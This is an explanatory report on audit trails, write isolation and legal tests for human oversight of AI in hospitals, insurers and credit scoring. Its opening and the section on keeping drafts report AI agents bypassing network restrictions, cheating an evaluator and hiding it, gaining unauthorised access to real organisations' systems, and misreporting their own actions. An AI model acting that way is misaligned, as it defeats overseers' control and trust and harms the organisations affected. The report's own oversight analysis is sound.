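*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument for independent records partly on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. A log that those agents could edit would have been of little use. Engineers saw independent evidence of some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

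A model's account of its own work can be wrong even when nothing is being concealed, because the account is also generated text. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, reported obeying a planted instruction that it had ignored. A model may also be wrong about which version it is or which records it used. The software around the model should therefore record these facts. The EHR server logs what the AI read, the service that runs the model records its version, and the commit adapter records what took effect.

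The log can still include the AI's explanation, as long as it is labeled as the AI's output. The AI must not have permission to change or delete entries, and the team that runs it shouldn't either. When Duke's testers reviewed Scout, they asked for logs that someone outside the team could verify.

### Tracing an incident through its approvals

Businesses also need to reconstruct who decided what. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an AI platform that helps three business lines at the Chinese technology company Tencent run their recommender systems, the software that chooses which products to show each customer. If the numbers for a product look wrong, the platform's agent diagnoses the problem and drafts a change to the settings. It then sends a card to a human operator through the company's chat program, and the card records which user approved which action and when. The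 cards follow a fixed format, and the company can replay them later.

Ao and colleagues kept the human decision because of two kinds of failure. The agent sometimes produced a sensible diagnosis that broke a business rule it had no access to. Operators also made decisions for reasons nobody had written down for it, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. This is a good argument for recording the operator's reason as well as the click. Without the reason, an investigator would see that a person rejected a sound proposal but not why.

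The platform also showed a more basic problem with relying on approvals. For one product, the live system applied a weight 67 times lower than the one operators could see in the settings. An investigator who checked only the settings would have been misled. An audit trail should therefore record the final value as read back from the system that uses it.

Tencent's approvals help with attribution, but they don't seem to provide write isolation, because the agent's own workflow resumes the task after an operator approves a card. The evidence for the cards is also limited. The platform ran for 78 days, but Ao and colleagues report on the cards from an eight-day pilot of 16 runs with test users.

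Knowing who approved a change doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on that information. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish *answerability*, which means someone can be asked to explain a decision, from *accountability*, which requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a penalty. They write about AI laboratories, but their proposed record would suit a hospital too. The record would include who challenged a decision before it took effect, what they said and how the decision-maker responded. If a pharmacist questions the potassium dose and the physician keeps it, the trail should include the question and the physician's written reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a name on the record should not make one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. A physician who has to approve hundreds of drafts on a short-staffed ward is at real risk of being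 blamed in this way.

### Billing checks with verbatim evidence

A record of an AI-assisted decision is more useful if it separates what fixed rules established from what a model judged. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built such a record for checking medical bills. Ordinary software finds the version of the fee catalogue valid on the treatment date. It then checks that each billing code exists, that the quantity is within its limit and that no two codes exclude each other. In their invented catalogue, the limit for drawing blood rises from two to three on 1 January 2025, so a bill for three blood draws can comply only if the treatment took place on or after that date.

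A language model then reads the clinical notes and judges whether they support each item, contradict it or lack required information. If it judges that the notes support or contradict an item, it must supply a quotation, and the software checks that those exact words appear in the notes. If they don't, or if the model fails to answer, the software marks the basis for the decision as incomplete. The log keeps the model's original judgment beside the adjusted one, so an auditor can tell a bad judgment from a missing quotation. A bill counts as supported only if it passes the fixed rules and every item is judged supported.

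Hölter and colleagues compared the contract with a simpler method, in which the model received the whole catalogue and decided everything itself. They used 36 synthetic cases and four models.

| Model | Correct with contract | Correct without | Wrongly accepted with contract | Wrongly accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
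| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

With the contract, the four models together reached 111 correct outcomes out of 144, down from 118, partly because the software rejected some correct judgments that lacked a valid quotation. Wrongly accepted bills fell from 16 to 6, but one model accounts for most of that drop. Listing the required documentation helped every model spot missing information. Gemma, for example, found 13 of 14 such items with the list and 7 without it.

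These numbers come from a single run on cases that Claude Fable 5 drafted and two of the researchers edited, so they are weak evidence about real bills. The contract's main benefit is that a reviewer can see why the software refused. A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the notes, so a reviewer still has to decide whether they are relevant.

### The prebill control plane

In US hospitals, staff normally turn a patient's chart into billing codes before the hospital submits a claim for the stay. Smith and Judeh's *prebill control plane* is a set of rules for reviewing records that AI has helped shape, and hospitals would apply it most visibly between those two steps. By then, notes, summaries, prompts and coding suggestions have all influenced the record, and staff can often still compare the nearly final version with its sources.

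Smith and Judeh want reviewers to look for three kinds of damage. An *unsupported addition* is a statement that goes beyond the evidence. A *clinically meaningful loss* occurs when a summary leaves out something that matters. In their invented case, a 34-year-old woman who takes oral contraceptives develops a blood clot in the lung after a long flight. The AI's summary is accurate but gives only a diagnosis and a treatment. It doesn't mention the flight or the contraceptives to the next physician, and it may not prompt anyone to review the chart. *Propagation* is the spread of either fault into later notes, codes and claims.

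The control plane has five parts. A physician-led group decides what each AI tool may do and when to stop using it. Reviewers can see the source of each important statement. The hospital tracks every change to models, prompts and templates, and it monitors error rates. It also keeps the drafts, edits, sign-offs and links to evidence, so auditors can tell what the AI produced, what the clinician changed and what the coder relied on.

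One of the proposed error rates comes from checking statements in a sample of finished records:

$$\text{unsupported-statement rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported}}{\text{supported} + \text{unsupported}}$$

Smith and Judeh separately report the statements that reviewers can't settle. Suppose reviewers check 200 statements and find 180 supported, 8 unsupported and 12 impossible to settle. Excluding those 12, the unsupported rate is 8 out of 188, or 4.3%. If all 12 were unsupported, it would be 20 out of 200, or 10%. A hospital that deletes its recordings and drafts will have more statements that reviewers can't settle, so its unsupported rate could look lower than it should.

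Smith and Judeh call the model conceptual and do not claim that it improves records, payments or safety. They suggest a pilot with one AI tool in one high-risk workflow. Its main measure would be how often reviewers send physicians a justified question about the record, followed later by how often the hospital corrects a claim or an insurer denies one. If neither changed, the hospital should put its effort elsewhere. The first measure is weak on its own because reviewers can ask more questions without making the record better. One of the article's affiliations is Accuity, a company that reviews hospital records before billing, so independent tests would be especially welcome.

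The timing also limits what the review can prevent. It could find an unsupported diagnosis before the claim goes out, but the patient will have taken the potassium long before then. Smith and Judeh therefore recommend checking at the point of care when an AI's output may affect an immediate clinical decision.

### Keeping or deleting drafts and recordings

Smith and Judeh want hospitals to keep AI drafts, but many organisations would rather delete them once someone has signed the final version. Organisations that use AI scribes also have to decide whether to keep the recording of the visit.

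The best reason to keep this material is that some faults come to light only later. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. It could not have found them this way if it had deleted the transcripts. For scribes, a recording can be the only evidence of an omission, because a fact missing from both the draft and the signed note will not show up when the two are compared.

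Privacy is the strongest argument for deletion. A recording may include a relative's illness, a family quarrel or a remark that the patient asked the physician not to write down. Someone who steals it gets far more than the note contains. European data protection law also forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it for their stated purpose.

Lawyers may worry that drafts will become evidence, but drafts can help either side. A draft with 40 where the final order has 20 shows that the physician was paying attention, while an invented examination left unchanged in the final record suggests the opposite. Routine deletion under a written policy is easier to defend than selective deletion after a complaint. In the US, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, so it needs a way to suspend any automatic deletion.

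Audio recordings and text drafts need little storage by a large hospital's standards. A fifteen-minute visit recorded at 32 kilobits a second takes up 3.6 megabytes, so a million visits need about 3.6 terabytes. A million text drafts of 10 kilobytes each need 10 gigabytes. Full traces of an AI's prompts, inputs and calls to other software can be much larger, but HL7 suggests that this detail may not be worth recording after a model's initial period of use. Linking to exact versions of chart data avoids storing the same results twice.

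A reasonable hospital policy would keep drafts as long as the entries they led to, out of view of clinicians who might mistake them for the record. It would delete most recordings a few weeks after the entry is signed, but keep a small random sample for longer, with patients' consent, to measure omissions. Keeping only a hash of a deleted draft would not be enough, because a hash can prove that a surviving copy is genuine but nobody can recover the text from it.

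### Electronic signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

The best-known US rule on electronic signatures is 21 CFR Part 11 (Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as those from drug trials and manufacturing. An electronic signature alone doesn't bring an ordinary hospital chart under the rule.

Part 11 requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can readily copy it to another record. Computers must generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail of entries and changes, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

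Part 11's requirement that a signature state its meaning is useful for AI drafts, because "reviewed and approved" describes a physician who signs a machine-written note more accurately than "author" does. Smith and Judeh make a related point about billing, where a clinician, a documentation reviewer and a coder make different judgments against different standards. A single "human approved" field would not distinguish these judgments. But Part 11 dates from 1997 and does not specifically require a record of the model's name, its prompt or the data it used. A company could follow Part 11's signature rules and still be unable to tell which sentences came from an AI.

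A US regulation that took effect on 26 May 2026 sets a standard for electronic signatures on the documents that providers attach to health insurance claims.

### US transparency rules for AI in health records

Meanwhile, the US government is asking EHR developers for less information about AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for EHR software, had required certified products to give users access to *source attributes*, which describe how a decision-support tool was built and tested. ONC's HTI-5 final rule, published in October 2026, removes these requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026.

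ONC reasoned that few clinicians looked at the information. That may be true, but ONC didn't account for investigators, who might need it only once, after an incident. The American Hospital Association told ONC that the data were critical for trust and patient safety, HealthDay reported during the debate. According to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves.

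The source attributes described a tool in general and did not show which tool had written a particular entry. The decision about audit logs matters more for tracing a potassium order. ONC had proposed removing the certification criteria for audit logs and tamper protection (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*), but the final rule keeps all the privacy and security criteria, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Certified EHRs will therefore still have to log who did what, although the rule no longer helps a hospital find out how the AI behind a draft works.

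ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether the proposal will include new transparency requirements. For now, a hospital has to set its own transparency requirements through its contracts. It should require vendors to identify the model and prompt version behind each draft, give notice before changing either, and hand over the original drafts if the contract ends.

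## When the law treats AI advice as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It sends the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. SCHUFA doesn't enter those decisions in the banks' records, so its scoring software is write-isolated. But in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that such a score can itself be an automated decision about the borrower.

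Write isolation determines who makes the final entry. Depending on the law, it may also matter how strongly the software influenced that person, whether they could check its reasoning, and whether anyone can prove they did.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree.

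In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions. The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

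The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include a calculated score.
2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. *The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

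The second step matters most for write isolation because the CJEU applied the "solely automated" condition to the score rather than to the bank's refusal. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would therefore not have changed the result.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

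Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to health data. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* notes that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that supply only a score.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the judgment rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If banks had often lent to people with low scores after looking at their income, the result could have been different. The CJEU's test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the court set no percentage.

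A high rate of agreement also doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the software's work. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 and accepts everything else agrees with the software 96% of the time, compared with 100% for a reviewer who never opens a file. To show that its reviewers make a difference, the insurer needs to know how often they overturn the software's wrong recommendations.

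### Later rulings and changes to Article 22

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to the public employment service, whose software sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Advisers had the final say on what support each person got, and a lower court had ruled that this kept the system outside Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the sorting could itself be a decision if it largely determined what advisers did. Because the software and the advisers belonged to the same organisation, this case is closer than SCHUFA to the situation in hospitals and insurers. It remains unclear how far the reasoning extends to clinical recommendations, such as a potassium dose.

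In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

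In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would widen an exception but not narrow the definition of "decision". The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, so a routine signature is weak protection there too.

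### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

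Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions, at least one of which the system must meet. The examples here are illustrative:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
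- It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by correcting the grammar of a letter.
- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a file.

A vendor cannot claim that a write-isolated system does only preparatory work if the system recommends an outcome, even though a person always makes the final entry. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final one. The Commission's draft also calls for a narrow reading of the exemptions, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*.

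Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission would assess connected systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. So if one program scores a loan applicant and another drafts the refusal, the vendor could not call both preparatory.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk and cannot use the exemption. A commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* considers this rule especially important for credit decisions. The GDPR's definition of profiling, which the AI Act adopts, includes automated evaluation of a person's health. Software that ranks emergency patients by their likely condition would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exemption, even if a nurse carefully reviews its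 ranking.

The potassium tool would probably be high-risk by the other route. In the EU, software that recommends treatment for a particular patient is usually a medical device, and most such software needs an outside assessment. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover regulated products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give buyers a useful warning that a vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting it in its sales material. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

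### Human oversight under Article 14, and the new dates

Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

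Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a system that writes entries itself could comply if people can monitor and stop it. A write-isolated system could still fail to comply if its users can't understand its advice. Time also matters, because a physician who has the authority to reject a potassium order but only 20 seconds to do so has little chance to use that authority.

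These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules without changing the text of Article 6(3) or Article 14.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

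A system on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could affect public hospitals.

Vendors that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The July regulation shortened the registration form but kept both duties, so a hospital or bank can ask to see the vendor's assessment.

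### The FDA's test for clinical decision support

In the US, a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. Software that qualifies does not need to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The FDA revised its reading of the law in January 2026. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or raw signals. Software may read a potassium result from the chart, but software that calculates the result from the laboratory instrument's signal is a device.
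2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the third criterion, software may list treatment options for low potassium, but it normally may not propose a single specific treatment. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Physicians can reasonably choose among several potassium doses, so software that proposes only 40 millimoles might not qualify for this exception. But the FDA's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic for a clinician to consider, which suggests the FDA interprets the exception fairly generously.

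For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what data the software needs, how its makers developed and tested it, and what patient information it has and lacks. A tool that proposes 40 millimoles should therefore state that it found no recent kidney test. A confident explanation that leaves this out would make independent review harder.

Clinicians also need time to review the software's reasoning. In the FDA's view, they are unlikely to have it when a decision is urgent, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. Urgency also makes automation bias worse. The FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion, according to Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Advice on a potassium of 2.1 with an irregular heartbeat would almost certainly count as urgent. The patient at 2.9 is harder to classify, and Covington's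 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

Write isolation helps software meet the third criterion, because software that places an order by itself has replaced the physician's judgement. It does little to meet the fourth, since a physician can have sole power to sign without knowing why the software recommended a dose. The FDA's test concerns what the software's makers intend and enable, not whether a particular physician reviewed the reasoning, so a product could pass even if some of its users sign without reading it.

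### Laws that require a clinician to deny insurance claims

Some US health insurance laws require more than an opportunity for a human to review the AI's output. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

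A similar rule took effect in Arizona on 1 July 2026. An insurer's medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The last requirement comes close to regulating how much a recommendation may influence the decision, as well as who has the authority to make it.

Many older Americans receive their public health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans. Under federal rules, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a case before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told plans that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient. A plan cannot stop paying for nursing home care based only on a predicted length of stay.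 The agency later proposed further rules on AI for 2026 but did not adopt them in its April 2025 final rule.

Write isolation suits these laws well because it prevents the software from issuing a denial itself. An insurer could also add a commit check that rejects any denial without a signature from a clinician licensed in the right field. But neither measure would show that the clinician considered the patient's circumstances.

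### Lawsuits over reviewers who followed an algorithm

Two insurers face lawsuits that depend on this difference. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software compared tests with diagnoses and flagged claims that didn't match its list. Physicians then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

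Patients sued, arguing that Cigna had let an algorithm make judgements it had promised a medical director would make. Cigna replies that the software is simple sorting technology used for common, low-cost tests, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead.

The other case concerns UnitedHealth and nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients were among those who sued in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the estimates to override physicians and disciplined employees who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides staff and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let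 those based on the insurance contract proceed. The contract described decisions as made by clinical staff and physicians and did not mention AI.

Neither ruling established that the allegations are true. If they are, the cases show two reasons a signature may not reflect the reviewer's own judgment. Reviewers in the first case had no time to form a view, while those in the second could form one but had reason to fear acting on it. An insurer can remove every write permission from its software and still have both problems.

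### Four legal tests compared

| Test | What has to be true | Where it matters | What write isolation contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | A qualified person makes the decision | Insurance-denial laws in California and Arizona; Medicare Advantage rules | A great deal, if the system also checks the signer's qualifications |
| Actual influence | The software's advice doesn't largely determine the outcome | GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA; AI Act Article 6(3) | Very little, because people can follow advice that they are free to reject |
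| Ability to review | The person has the information, time and power to disagree | FDA's fourth criterion; AI Act Article 14 | Some, because the entry waits for a person, but it adds no explanation and no time |
| Evidence of review | Records show that a person considered the case | GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance; lawsuits over denials | Some, because someone must sign, but a signature doesn't prove attention |

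An organisation that has to reduce the software's actual influence needs to change how people use its advice, for instance by having reviewers decide before seeing it. It also needs to remove any target for agreeing with the software.

Review times, like saved drafts, can help either side in a lawsuit. An insurer might be tempted to stop recording them, but it would then have little evidence to show a court, even if its reviewers had been careful.

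### Liability for the person who signs

Suppose a physician signs an AI-drafted order for 40 millimoles of potassium, and the patient, whose kidneys are failing, dies. On one view, the physician is as responsible as if they had written the order by hand. Malpractice law generally compares a physician's conduct with that of a reasonably careful colleague, who would have checked the kidney result. Price, Gerke and Cohen similarly concluded in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that, under US law, physicians who follow the standard of care are mostly safe from liability even if they reject an AI's advice, but risk liability if they depart from that standard on the AI's advice and the patient is harmed.

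This view has practical advantages. The patient's family knows whom to sue, and the physician has a reason to read before signing. If the software's involvement excused physicians, they could reduce their liability by checking less.

The opposing view is that the signature puts the blame on the person with the least control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The hospital chose the software, set the number of drafts and decided how much time physicians have for them. The vendor knows far more than physicians do about the software's faults. Physicians predictably miss some errors in machine advice, as the mammogram experiment showed, so punishing one physician for a miss does little to prevent more misses.

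The second view is more convincing about prevention, but it doesn't justify excusing every signer. A physician who had the kidney result on the screen and ignored it is more to blame than one who had to clear 200 drafts in an hour. Courts can also hold several parties liable at once, the physician for careless review, the hospital for unsafe staffing and the vendor for a defective product.

EU law is about to make claims against vendors easier. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A vendor whose defective software harms a patient can't reduce its liability to that patient by showing that a physician should have caught the error. Write isolation therefore doesn't give the vendor that defence, though it may still try to recover money from the hospital under their contract.

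Liability can also discourage physicians from disagreeing with the software. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had found it. A physician who expects this reaction may accept a doubtful suggestion because the record of rejecting it could look bad later. Hospitals that want independent review should commit, in their policies and insurance arrangements, to defending a physician who rejects the software's advice for a sound clinical reason, even if the advice turns out to be right.

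## Cases where software may make the final entry

Software has made some final entries in medical records for decades. The potassium result of 2.9 may have reached the chart without anyone approving it, because many laboratories release routine results automatically. Other software now reports on eye screenings and normal chest X-rays, and Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions. In each case, people approve a rule or a product in advance instead of approving each entry. This is level A3 on Liu and Liu's gradient.

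### Laboratory results released under fixed rules

When an analyser measures a blood sample, the laboratory has to decide whether the result is fit to report. In *autoverification*, software makes that decision by fixed rules. A laboratory might release a potassium result only if all of these hold (the limits are illustrative):

- The analyser correctly measured control samples with a known potassium level.
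- The analyser raised no error flag.
- The sample shows little sign of burst blood cells, which leak potassium.
- The result is between 3.0 and 5.8.
- The result differs from the patient's previous one by less than 1.0.

A result that passes goes straight into the chart. Under these rules, a result of 2.9 would go to a technologist, who might check the sample and phone the ward. The software can't alter the number or order treatment.

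Each rule has a right answer, so the laboratory can test the software with old and invented results before relying on it. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, expects this testing, along with a record of which results the software released and a quick way to suspend automatic release. Testing shows that the software follows the rules, but the rules can miss errors. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong patient's name and the two patients have similar potassium levels, the software will release the result.

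A badly calibrated analyser can produce hundreds of wrong results before anyone notices. The laboratory then turns off automatic release, has technologists check each result, and repeats the affected tests. US federal rules require the laboratory to promptly notify whoever ordered a test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions.

Holding a doubtful result also carries a risk. In the earlier commit-check example, the patient's potassium went from 3.0 to 5.2 in under an hour, so the last rule would hold the 5.2 for a technologist. If the EHR had no record of the newer test in the meantime, the commit check at 09:06 would still find 3.0 and allow the potassium order. The laboratory should therefore notify the EHR that a newer result is pending while the 5.2 is on hold.

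### Eye screening without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then recommends a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, unless it rejects the photographs as too poor to judge. It is for adults with diabetes who haven't previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it doesn't check for other eye diseases.

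A 2018 study by Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, on 900 people at 10 primary care sites, using an expert reading centre as the standard. Among patients with usable photographs, the software detected 87.2% of those who needed a referral and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. If 100 out of 1,000 patients needed a referral, it would miss about 13 and send about 84 others to a specialist unnecessarily. The specialist would correct those 84 errors, but the 13 missed patients would be wrongly reassured. Yearly screening gives the clinic another chance to find their disease, which usually progresses slowly.

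Without AI screening, many patients would have no eye examination. In a 2024 randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered AI screening at their clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination.

### Reports on normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European clearance in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own if it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists read the rest.

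Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the reference standard. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), but its confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Of the 130 X-rays it would have reported as normal, 10 (nearly 8%) were abnormal. Most patients in the sample had abnormal X-rays, so that share should be lower in a healthier population. The hospitals' original radiology reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, though many of the missed findings were minor.

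In a 2024 study of another product, the same group found that the AI, at a cautious setting, could match or beat radiologists' rate of critical misses. But the AI's mistakes were more serious on average. Both studies used past images, so neither shows what happens when physicians rely on the automatic reports.

When software wrongly reports an X-ray as normal, the error is hard to discover because nobody has a reason to look again. A hospital that uses such software needs radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared. If the hospital checks only the patients who come back with symptoms, it will learn about the software's errors late.

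### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. The terms, signed in October 2025, are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

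The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled ones. The list includes furosemide, a diuretic that often lowers potassium, but not potassium chloride.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. A chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

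Under the original agreement, human review would decrease in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move.

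Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later phases, when the physician may not have seen it. The office treats a renewal the physician hasn't seen as approved through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. Under the agreement, the state also can't discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber. A physician's name on a renewal can therefore mean either that a physician reviewed it or that one approved a protocol months earlier, so the record needs to show which.

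### The first five months

As of August 2026 the pilot was still in phase 1, with a physician approving every renewal, so its results so far come from AI recommendations that people checked before they took effect. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician looked at the case if the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

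The 97% is less reassuring than it looks, because the second review can only raise the agreement rate. Nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician accepted, some of which might have been wrong. The choice of figure could also decide whether software advances. Utah's newer pilot for acne treatment requires 95% agreement, which Doctronic would meet with the 97% figure but not with the 91%.

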